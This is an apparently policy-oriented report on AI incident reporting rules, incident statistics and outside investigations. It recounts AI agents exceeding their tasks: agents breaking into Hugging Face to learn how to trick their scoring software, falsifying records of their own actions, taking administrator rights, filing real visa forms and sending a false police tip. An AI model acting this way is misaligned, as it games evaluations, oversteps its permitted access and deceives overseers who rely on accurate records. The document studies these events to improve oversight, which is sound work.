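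The clause also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the event arguably falls outside it, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, not to hacking.

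They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to show, because the event was so far from causing mass injury or damage. But the law's list of dangerous conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. Because the event was small in scale, someone who wanted to apply the clause would have to argue that it revealed a materially higher risk of an attack with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

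Even moderate doubt about each element makes a duty to report unlikely. Suppose a lawyer at OpenAI estimates a 50 percent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 percent chance that it would find the evaluation exclusion did not apply, and a 30 percent chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If the three findings are independent, the chance that the company had to report is 12 percent.

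The state also concluded that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the suit alleges that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. If the allegation is accurate, the state learned the number through an investigation, months after a reporting law took effect.

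OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the event arguably led to none of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be.

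The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In the separate RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The definition of a reportable incident is so unclear that an outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI did more than the law required in July or broke the law later.

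The Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets the federal definition of a control incident, because the agents went beyond their task without being told to and defeated the controls meant to contain them.

### The visa applications

The second real event, which Hoefer describes, did far less damage. An Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

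State law would not require a report. Nobody was hurt, Hoefer's account gives no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, and an incomplete form does not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The event also led to none of the outcomes in the EU definition.

It was probably a control incident under the federal guidance. Anthropic could not have followed that guidance at the time because the agencies had not yet published it. The model acted outside the scope of its task, and the agencies give unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of what such an incident could involve. The main doubt is whether the actions were "significant", since nobody processed the forms. But the definition does not require any effect on an outside party, so significance cannot depend only on what the State Department did with them.

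| Event | State laws | EU "serious incident" | US "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably not; deception clause in doubt | Disputed | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| Wren's payroll error (invented) | No | Probably not | Probably |

The visa applications and the payroll error were harmless or minor, but both show the model's tendency to use the real version of something when the practice version was unavailable. If other developers had heard about the visa forms in May, they could have checked their own models for this tendency before one of them acted on a real payroll or a hospital's real prescriptions.

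### A duty that depends on its own answer

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the deception clause is circular. A developer has to report only if a model used deception and demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, but often nobody can establish either without the information that incident reports are meant to provide.

Suppose Larkfield's monitoring shows that Wren contacted an outside server during a test. The cause may be a configuration mistake, or Wren may have disguised the connection to get past the monitoring. To find out whether it has to report the event, Larkfield must do much of the investigation that a report ought to prompt. Larkfield also decides when to stop investigating, and while the cause is still unclear, it can reasonably say that it has discovered no critical safety incident.

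Waiting until an investigation is complete can also delay a warning to the victims. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

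Article 73 of the EU AI Act solves part of the problem by requiring a provider to report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. But this lower standard applies only to the cause, and a serious incident must still have occurred. A legislature could extend the standard to deception and loss of control by requiring developers to report reasonable grounds for suspecting either one.

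Arnold and Llerena also argue that governments would learn little new from reports of mass casualties or enormous damage. Governments would already know about the damage, but they might not know its cause. If a hospital's network fails and patients die, everyone will know about the deaths, but perhaps only the developer will know that its model was involved. The harm-based categories therefore help explain disasters but do little to prevent the first one.

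Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks, rather than on a list of harms. Such events include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. The Hugging Face intrusion qualifies on all of these grounds except biology. Because this test is vaguer than a casualty count, they would give an agency limited authority to write detailed rules and to change them as some kinds of event become familiar.

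### The case for narrow duties

Supporters of narrow definitions worry about cost, too many minor reports and confidentiality. California's legislators wrote into the law that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and KQED reports that they softened the bill to overcome industry opposition.

Noise could be the most serious of these problems. Suppose Wren handles five million tasks a day and takes a significant uninstructed action in one of every 100,000. If Larkfield had to report each one, it would send 50 reports a day, or about 18,000 a year, for a single model. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review every critical safety incident report from developers. If one report in 1,000 involved a serious danger, the office's staff would have to find about 18 among 18,000. The federal agencies have not solved this problem either, since they list severity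 scores for control incidents as future work.

Reports can also be dangerous if they leak. A useful account of the Hugging Face intrusion would explain which weaknesses the agents exploited, and other companies might still have the same ones. California's legislature gave a similar reason for keeping reports out of public records, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

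A broad reporting duty may discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments uncover, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to do them badly or not at all.

There are several proposals for reducing the drawbacks of incident reporting. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice and provide the details later. For less urgent events, it could report periodically, combining similar cases and removing identifying details. Larkfield could then report its 18,000 events as a table of counts, with full accounts of the few worst cases. Lawmakers could keep today's narrow categories for the most demanding disclosures and use broader ones where a company only has to complete a short form.

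This answers the cost objection well, because California's form is already short. A narrow definition with complicated elements can also be expensive to apply, since a company may need both engineers and lawyers to decide whether an event is covered. The noise objection is stronger, but it depends on where the events happen. If the Attorney General's figure is right, OpenAI lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, few enough for a small office to review one by one. Uninstructed actions in public use could be far more common, and for those, counts and samples would be more practical than individual reports.

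Secrecy is harder to resolve, because the officials who could act on a report may work for a different government from the one that receives it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, because states often lack the expertise to handle national security risks. Wider sharing would make the reports more useful but also increase the chance of a leak.

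### Models below the compute threshold

However broadly a law defines an incident, the definition applies only to models the law covers. The three state laws cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations, and its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

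Suppose Larkfield trains a base model with 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses another 0.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to turn it into Wren. The total is 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so Wren is below the threshold. If Larkfield then improves Wren with a further 0.15 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and calls the result Wren 2, the total rises to 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above the threshold. If Wren 2 deceived Larkfield's engineers, Larkfield might have to report it, but it would not have to report the same behaviour by Wren. Training Wren 2 makes Larkfield a frontier developer, but the reporting duty covers only incidents involving its frontier models. The law encourages reports about other models but does not require them.

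This gap may be large. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted computation as California's law does, that law would not require Anthropic to report a critical safety incident involving any of those models, even one that killed people. Anthropic would still have duties under other laws and could report voluntarily.

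Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so people outside the company could have wrongly assumed that the state law covered certain models. The Hugging Face analysis has a similar weakness, because it assumes that OpenAI's models were above the threshold.

The EU's threshold for general-purpose models also counts cumulative training computation, but at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations it is ten times lower than the state laws' threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore fall under Article 55 but not under the state laws. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation if they are comparably capable. The voluntary federal guidance describes its audience by what their agents can do and gives no compute figure.

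A compute threshold has practical advantages over a capability threshold. A company can work out before training whether the law will apply, and the answer doesn't depend on evaluations, which may not elicit everything a model can do. But compute was supposed to identify frontier models, and Kaplan's statement suggests that it no longer does so reliably.

California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. By law, the department must consider how simple a definition is to apply, how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can check this.

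### The proposed federal law

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report that a model has escaped their control, though existing rules cover some of the consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no duty to disclose it if investors, consumers and personal data are unaffected.

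The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would fill part of this gap. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, or loss of control of a model. None of these triggers requires proof of injury, and loss of control does not require proof of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have counted. The visa applications are less certain to have counted, because the bill leaves some doubt about when a developer has lost control.

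The bill would require little more detail in a report than California's law does, and it would give the federal government no power to demand documents when a report is vague. It would also displace the state laws on incident reporting. Because it keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would not require reports about most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

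## What a collection of incident reports can and cannot show

Suppose a state office has collected 40 reports from the past year in which Wren changed a live system after a practice copy failed to load, as it did in the payroll case. The reports are good evidence that this kind of failure happens and recurs. They are usually poor evidence that it is becoming more frequent, or that it is rare for a product so many people use, because those claims depend on numbers that the reports don't include.

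### What a few reports can establish

One well-documented report shows that a failure can happen, just as one success establishes a lower bound on a capability. To conclude this, the official only has to be confident that the event happened and that Wren caused it.

Reports show that a failure recurs only if they describe at least two separate events, and it is easy to count one event several times. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched a public monitor of AI incidents for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories that were not about individual cases, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Three cases are enough to show recurrence, but the nearly tenfold rise in entries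 mostly reflected increased news coverage.

A developer can show recurrence more convincingly because it has records of each event. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the models' actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Other developers can test their own models for these behaviours without knowing how common they are.

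*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, notes that public incident databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Two entries may therefore look alike but have different causes, which only an investigation could establish.

### The missing denominator

The next year, the office receives 80 reports, and the number of tasks people give Wren rises from 10 million a year to 40 million. Reports per million tasks fall from four to two, so Wren appears to have become twice as safe.

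This conclusion assumes that people caught and reported the same share of incidents in both years. Suppose they reported 40 percent in the first year, when most customers checked Wren's work, and only 10 percent in the second, when fewer did. In that case, there were 100 incidents in the first year and 800 in the second, and the true rate doubled.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
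| Reports | 40 | 80 | Doubled |
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million | Quadrupled |
| Reports per million tasks | 4 | 2 | Halved |
| Share of incidents reported | 40% | 10% | Fell by three-quarters |
| True incidents | 100 | 800 | Rose eightfold |
| True incidents per million tasks | 10 | 20 | Doubled |

The number of reports is R = E × r × p, where E is *exposure* (here, the number of tasks), r is the true rate of incidents per task, and p is the share of incidents that people report. Mengesha and colleagues separate the same three factors. Even if Larkfield tells the official how many tasks Wren handled, she cannot calculate r without knowing p.

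The official can sometimes read the trend without knowing p, because p cancels out if it is the same in both years. In this example, the true rate fell only if people still reported more than 20 percent of incidents in the second year, so she has to judge whether the reporting share could have halved. It easily might have if customers had begun to leave Wren running overnight. A new reporting law could raise that share and make a product look more dangerous while it was getting safer.

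Regulators of self-driving cars have a similar problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that they can't estimate risk from a count of crashes unless they also know how far the cars drove. Severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in safety.

### How entries get into the databases

People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By 21 September 2026, the newest incident number on the database's front page was 1697 and the newest report number was 7977.

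The database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading clusters in the new entries as measures of how often harms occurred. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, equivalent to more than a third of the increase. Editors also add old events. A Kansas police lieutenant's use of a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife was reported by a local television station in 2022 but added only in September 2026.

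The same caution applies to longer trends. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the database's incident reports rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. These figures count reports, and AI use was also growing quickly, so they don't by themselves show that AI systems became more likely to cause harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection with much less human editing, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software scans the news, groups articles about the same event and uses AI to label them. The monitor listed about 19,672 entries in early December 2026. This total is not a count of harmful events because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. Recent examples of hazards are the test of an Indian military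 drone, a warning from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a cryptocurrency exchange's fund for defending against attacks on encryption.

The OECD's monitor has also been growing faster. It listed about 16,379 entries in mid-July and about 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 75 a week, and then grew by roughly 225 a week. More events, more coverage or a change in the software could explain this. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Comparing incidents with all AI news partly corrects for growing media interest, but the number of articles about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

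### What the news leaves out

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the AI Incident Database. Almost all of those that do come from English-language media. The number of reports attached to an incident is also an unreliable measure of its importance, because one prolific submitter often supplies many of them, stopping when new articles add nothing interesting or when he or she runs out of time.

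*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9 percent of incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository, were in the United States, with Britain next at 6.5 percent. A country with few entries may have few incidents, little AI, or few reporters whose work reaches the repository's maintainers.

News coverage also favours sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections. It warns that the collections probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because there is rarely a single event to report. None of the incident records included a child's own account.

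Incident databases built from news reports overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This does not show that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and reporters follow the company closely.

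These biases barely weaken the evidence that a kind of failure happens, because a biased sample can still contain real events. But comparing countries or companies with such a sample requires correcting for how the events were chosen.

### An attempt to supply the denominator

The databases don't record how often people talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate it. They combined survey and web-traffic data with figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million such conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million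 of the 2025 conversations.

By these estimates, the number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. Chatbots were becoming safer per conversation, although the total alone would suggest the opposite. But more people were getting bad responses, so the lower rate is no reason to dismiss the problem.

The fall in the rate is less certain than the amount of data suggests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by an estimated share of bad responses, so the estimates of how many people use chatbots largely cancel out of the rate. The fall depends mainly on OpenAI's own tests of how ChatGPT handles difficult conversations, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. They report medium confidence and give a weight of 58.6 percent to the conclusion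 that use rose while harm per use fell.

No trend could be determined for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce how often they try and failed attacks usually go unreported.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company detected the tip in late September, according to Hoefer, and told the police in early October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

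The police criticised the delay. Most of it, about ten weeks, came before Anthropic knew what had happened. A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would not have shortened those ten weeks. The website had held the tip since July, but nothing had alerted the police that an AI model wrote it.

Other cases took longer to find.

| Event | When it happened | When someone found or reported it |
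|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic detected it in late September |
| Attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce reported them to the government on 28 September |
| Fourth Claude intrusion during hacking tests | January | Anthropic identified it in August |

Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. At the end of August, a complete list of known incidents would not have included the Philadelphia tip. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows a correction called *nowcasting* from the study of epidemics. Suppose that, in past records, only half of the incidents that eventually became known did so within three months. If the office knows of 20 incidents that happened about three months ago, it would estimate that about 40 from that time will eventually become known. Counts of more recent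 incidents need a larger correction because those incidents have had less time to become known. The method works only if delays stay about the same length, and it does not account for incidents that nobody will ever report.

An absence of reports is especially weak evidence that a failure is rare, and it is no evidence at all if nobody is looking for incidents. If each incident independently has a 1 percent chance of reaching the office, a year without reports rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only totals of about 300 incidents or more. The arithmetic is the same as for 299 test trials without a failure.

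A search through a known set of records can give much better evidence that a kind of incident is rare than a collection of reports can. When Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for intrusions like the four it knew about, it at least knew how many transcripts it had searched. The result still depends on how many intrusions the scan would miss, but Anthropic could measure the miss rate by planting known examples among the transcripts.

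### Aviation and drug safety

Older reporting systems work without complete counts. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. NASA treats its counts as minimums and relies mainly on the written accounts to identify hazards.

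Drug regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects. Patients and doctors usually send them voluntarily, while manufacturers have to pass on those they receive. Regulators treat an unusual pattern as a *signal*, a reason to investigate whether the drug is responsible. In 1999, for example, US officials had 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. They recommended suspending its use while they investigated. The reports justified this temporary precaution, but estimating the risk required a study comparing affected infants with healthy ones. The study confirmed a much higher risk soon after vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

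Drug regulators can look for signals of a side effect without knowing how many people take a drug. They compare the share of the drug's reports that mention the side effect with the same share for other drugs. To apply this to AI agents, suppose 30 of 200 reports about Wren (15 percent) involve unauthorised changes to live systems, compared with 100 of 5,000 reports about other agents (2 percent). The ratio of 7.5 is a good reason to look more closely at Wren. It doesn't prove that Wren makes such changes more often, since news of the payroll error may have prompted its customers to look for them.

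Larkfield could check the signal more easily than a drug company can. It could give Wren 1,000 tasks in which the practice copy loads and 1,000 in which it does not, and compare what Wren does.

In other respects, AI is harder to monitor than aviation or drugs. A pilot usually knows about a close call, but an AI agent's user may be asleep when something goes wrong, and the victim may not know that an AI system was involved. Aviation authorities also know how many flights there are, while most data on AI use belongs to private companies. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, whereas Larkfield may replace Wren within months, so reports about the old model may be of little use for judging the new one.

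The incentives also differ, because NASA's system protects individuals who report their own mistakes, while an AI developer reporting an incident is often a company with a lot to lose in court. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI recommends trying *safe harbours*, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. If the protection were too broad, a company could avoid responsibility for serious harm by reporting it. The aviation rule limits this danger by excluding accidents and crimes.

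In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's, and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Many of them work in insurance, which would use the data to set prices. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims. Such claims cannot show how often treatment goes wrong, but Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply.

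### Agents that no developer watches

These arrangements all depend on somebody being able to observe the system. If people run an open model on their own computers, its developer has no logs to search and may never hear about an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should cover everyone involved in deploying a model, not only the company that trained it. They also want cheaper reporting, common standards and clear rules on conflicts of interest.

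In a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The experiment does not show that anyone has released such a worm. If somebody did, the first useful reports would probably come from victims, security researchers or companies that host servers.

Outside reporters can often establish that something happened without being able to identify the model or its operator. For example, Transluce found the attempts on Library and Archives Canada and told the Canadian government, which said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), the tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company.

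Independent reports can also help to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Suppose that in the first year of the invented example, a research group finds 30 Wren incidents by its own methods, and 12 of them are among the office's 40 reports. The office therefore caught 40 percent of the incidents the group found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. In the second year, the group finds 50 incidents, and only five are among the office's 80 reports. The office's share has fallen to 10 percent, and the estimated total is 800.

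Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If the office and the researchers both rely on the news, they will tend to find the same dramatic cases, and the estimate will be too low. For an open model that no developer monitors, the two lists could come from hosting companies and from victims, if each group collects its reports separately and records enough detail to match events across the lists.

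## What an incident investigation adds to a report

Two independent lists of incidents can show roughly how often Wren has changed a live system, but not why. Finding the cause takes an *investigation*, in which someone tests explanations of an event against evidence. A *notice* only states that something happened, and a *report* is the developer's own account of it.

The Hugging Face intrusion led to a notice, a report and an outside investigation. Hugging Face gave notice of the break-in on 16 July 2026. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same day, outside researchers published their own investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

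| | Claim it supports | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Something happened to these systems at about this time | Somebody who noticed, and somewhere to send the message |
| Report | This is what the developer thinks happened | The developer's own logs and staff |
| Investigation | This explanation fits the evidence better than the alternatives | Preserved logs, access to staff and models, authority to compel, freedom to publish |

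Investigators need the logs because staff may never have seen what the agents did, and they need staff to explain how the logs were made. With access to the model, investigators can recreate the situation and change one condition at a time. They need authority to compel disclosure when a company is unwilling to hand something over. If they cannot publish freely, readers cannot tell whether they found nothing or had to leave out what they found.

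### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits.

| Subject | What the researchers had | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI chose the dates; related behaviour began in May and continued after 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added | Nothing on training causes, safeguards or planned fixes |
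| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | No access to the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | – |
| Publication | Their own report | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Money | No payment | About $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI |

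The records showed much of what the agents did. To check for gaps, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message-board activity.

The investigation also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could trick it. Early reports had said they were trying to steal the answers. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which bears on the deception clause in California's law. But the reasoning the researchers saw was about fooling the software, not people, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

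Better data changed the researchers' conclusions. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, but more followed. On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is likely to make the intrusion look like the agents' main purpose. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whatever else they had done. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly".

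About 7 percent of the transcripts used as evidence contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board in any important way.

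The three researchers also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. The report's counts depend heavily on this automated reading, so they are less certain than the passages the researchers checked themselves.

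The inquiry did not establish how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The researchers also did not check OpenAI's report, because they did not see it before publication.

METR had described a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

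### Criticism of the terms

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI, which had a large stake in the outcome, chose the investigators and decided what they could see. They credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, and accept that it may have had legitimate reasons for limiting their access. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer access.

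The argument for the investigation is that the likely alternative in August was no outside inquiry. The public would then have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, and Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also twice let the researchers return when they pointed out gaps in their data. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

Because access was voluntary, METR worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It discloses that this worry influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, though readers cannot measure how much. METR stands by its substantive claims, and a reader can reasonably rely on them while suspecting that a less dependent investigator would have written a harsher report.

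Voluntary access was better than none in this case because no authority was ready to carry out a comparable inquiry. It would be a mistake for governments to treat voluntary inquiries as a reason not to create compulsory ones.

### Gaps in the reporting rules

GovAI used the case in September to argue for seven changes to reporting rules. They fill four gaps.

| Gap | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Nobody has to report some revealing events | Cover near misses; cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use |
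| Only the developer examines the cause | Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events; improve agent attribution; specify which data developers must preserve |
| Companies have reasons to stay quiet | Pilot safe harbours |
| Lessons stay inside one company | Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons across the industry |

The changes depend on one another. If California only added a requirement to report near misses, its officials would receive more accounts they could not check. The EU already expects providers to write a root cause analysis under its code of practice, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

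Investigators could not give every report the attention this one received. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, as California alleges, investigating every case on this scale would cost over $32 million in computing alone. Most of those events were probably far smaller. A rule would still need to define "sufficiently serious", preferably to include near misses that reveal a new kind of failure.

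It also has to settle who investigates. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency for significant AI incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some critics think the developers rely too heavily on a few small nonprofits, including METR and Redwood, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. OpenAI did use one, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Such a firm can trace an intrusion well, but explaining why a model carried it out takes different expertise. A public agency could hire both kinds of expert and, if lawmakers gave it the power, demand records that a company had withheld.

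### Evidence, recovery and notification

Investigators can use only the evidence that survives the company's first response. In voluntary guidance issued in October, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and to stop the unwanted activity. The company should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives who know the risks to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

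Good containment can destroy evidence. The agencies recommend infrastructure that a company discards after a single task, and the logs can be lost with it. In the OpenAI case, automatic resets of the agents' workspaces erased parts of the transcripts. A developer can avoid this by continuously copying logs to a place that agents cannot reach. The logs should also include exact times, since METR had to reconstruct when actions happened.

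Investigators need to be able to use a preserved model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the incident, which was sensible containment but prevented the researchers from testing explanations on it. A preservation rule could require the company to keep a working copy in an isolated environment for investigators.

EU law deals with part of this problem. According to *Incident response*, an unofficial guide, Article 73(6) of the AI Act says providers must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If Larkfield retrained Wren the morning after the payroll error, nobody could tell from the new version why the old one had behaved as it did. The guide makes an exception for a system still causing harm. Even then, Larkfield could usually save a copy before changing anything.

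The last three federal practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Despite their place on the list, a short notice should go to victims well before the investigation ends, as OpenAI's month-long delay in the Medicare case showed. The agencies also recommend a way for outsiders to report incidents to the developer, since a victim may be the first to notice one.

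### Candour and liability

The most useful sentence in Larkfield's report might be "Wren did this twice in testing, and we released it anyway." It would lead other developers to recheck their own test results, and it would also help the 300 people who received the wrong pay prove that Larkfield knew about the risk.

Suppose victims of a more serious error would sue for $10 million, and a frank report gives them a 60 percent chance of winning. Reporting then costs Larkfield $6 million on average. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it faces the same lawsuit plus a $1 million fine, or $7 million on average. On money alone, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 86 percent.

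A safe harbour changes this calculation. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose. If courts could not use the report and the victims' chance of winning fell to 20 percent, reporting would cost Larkfield $2 million, and Larkfield would be better off reporting whenever the chance of discovery was above 29 percent.

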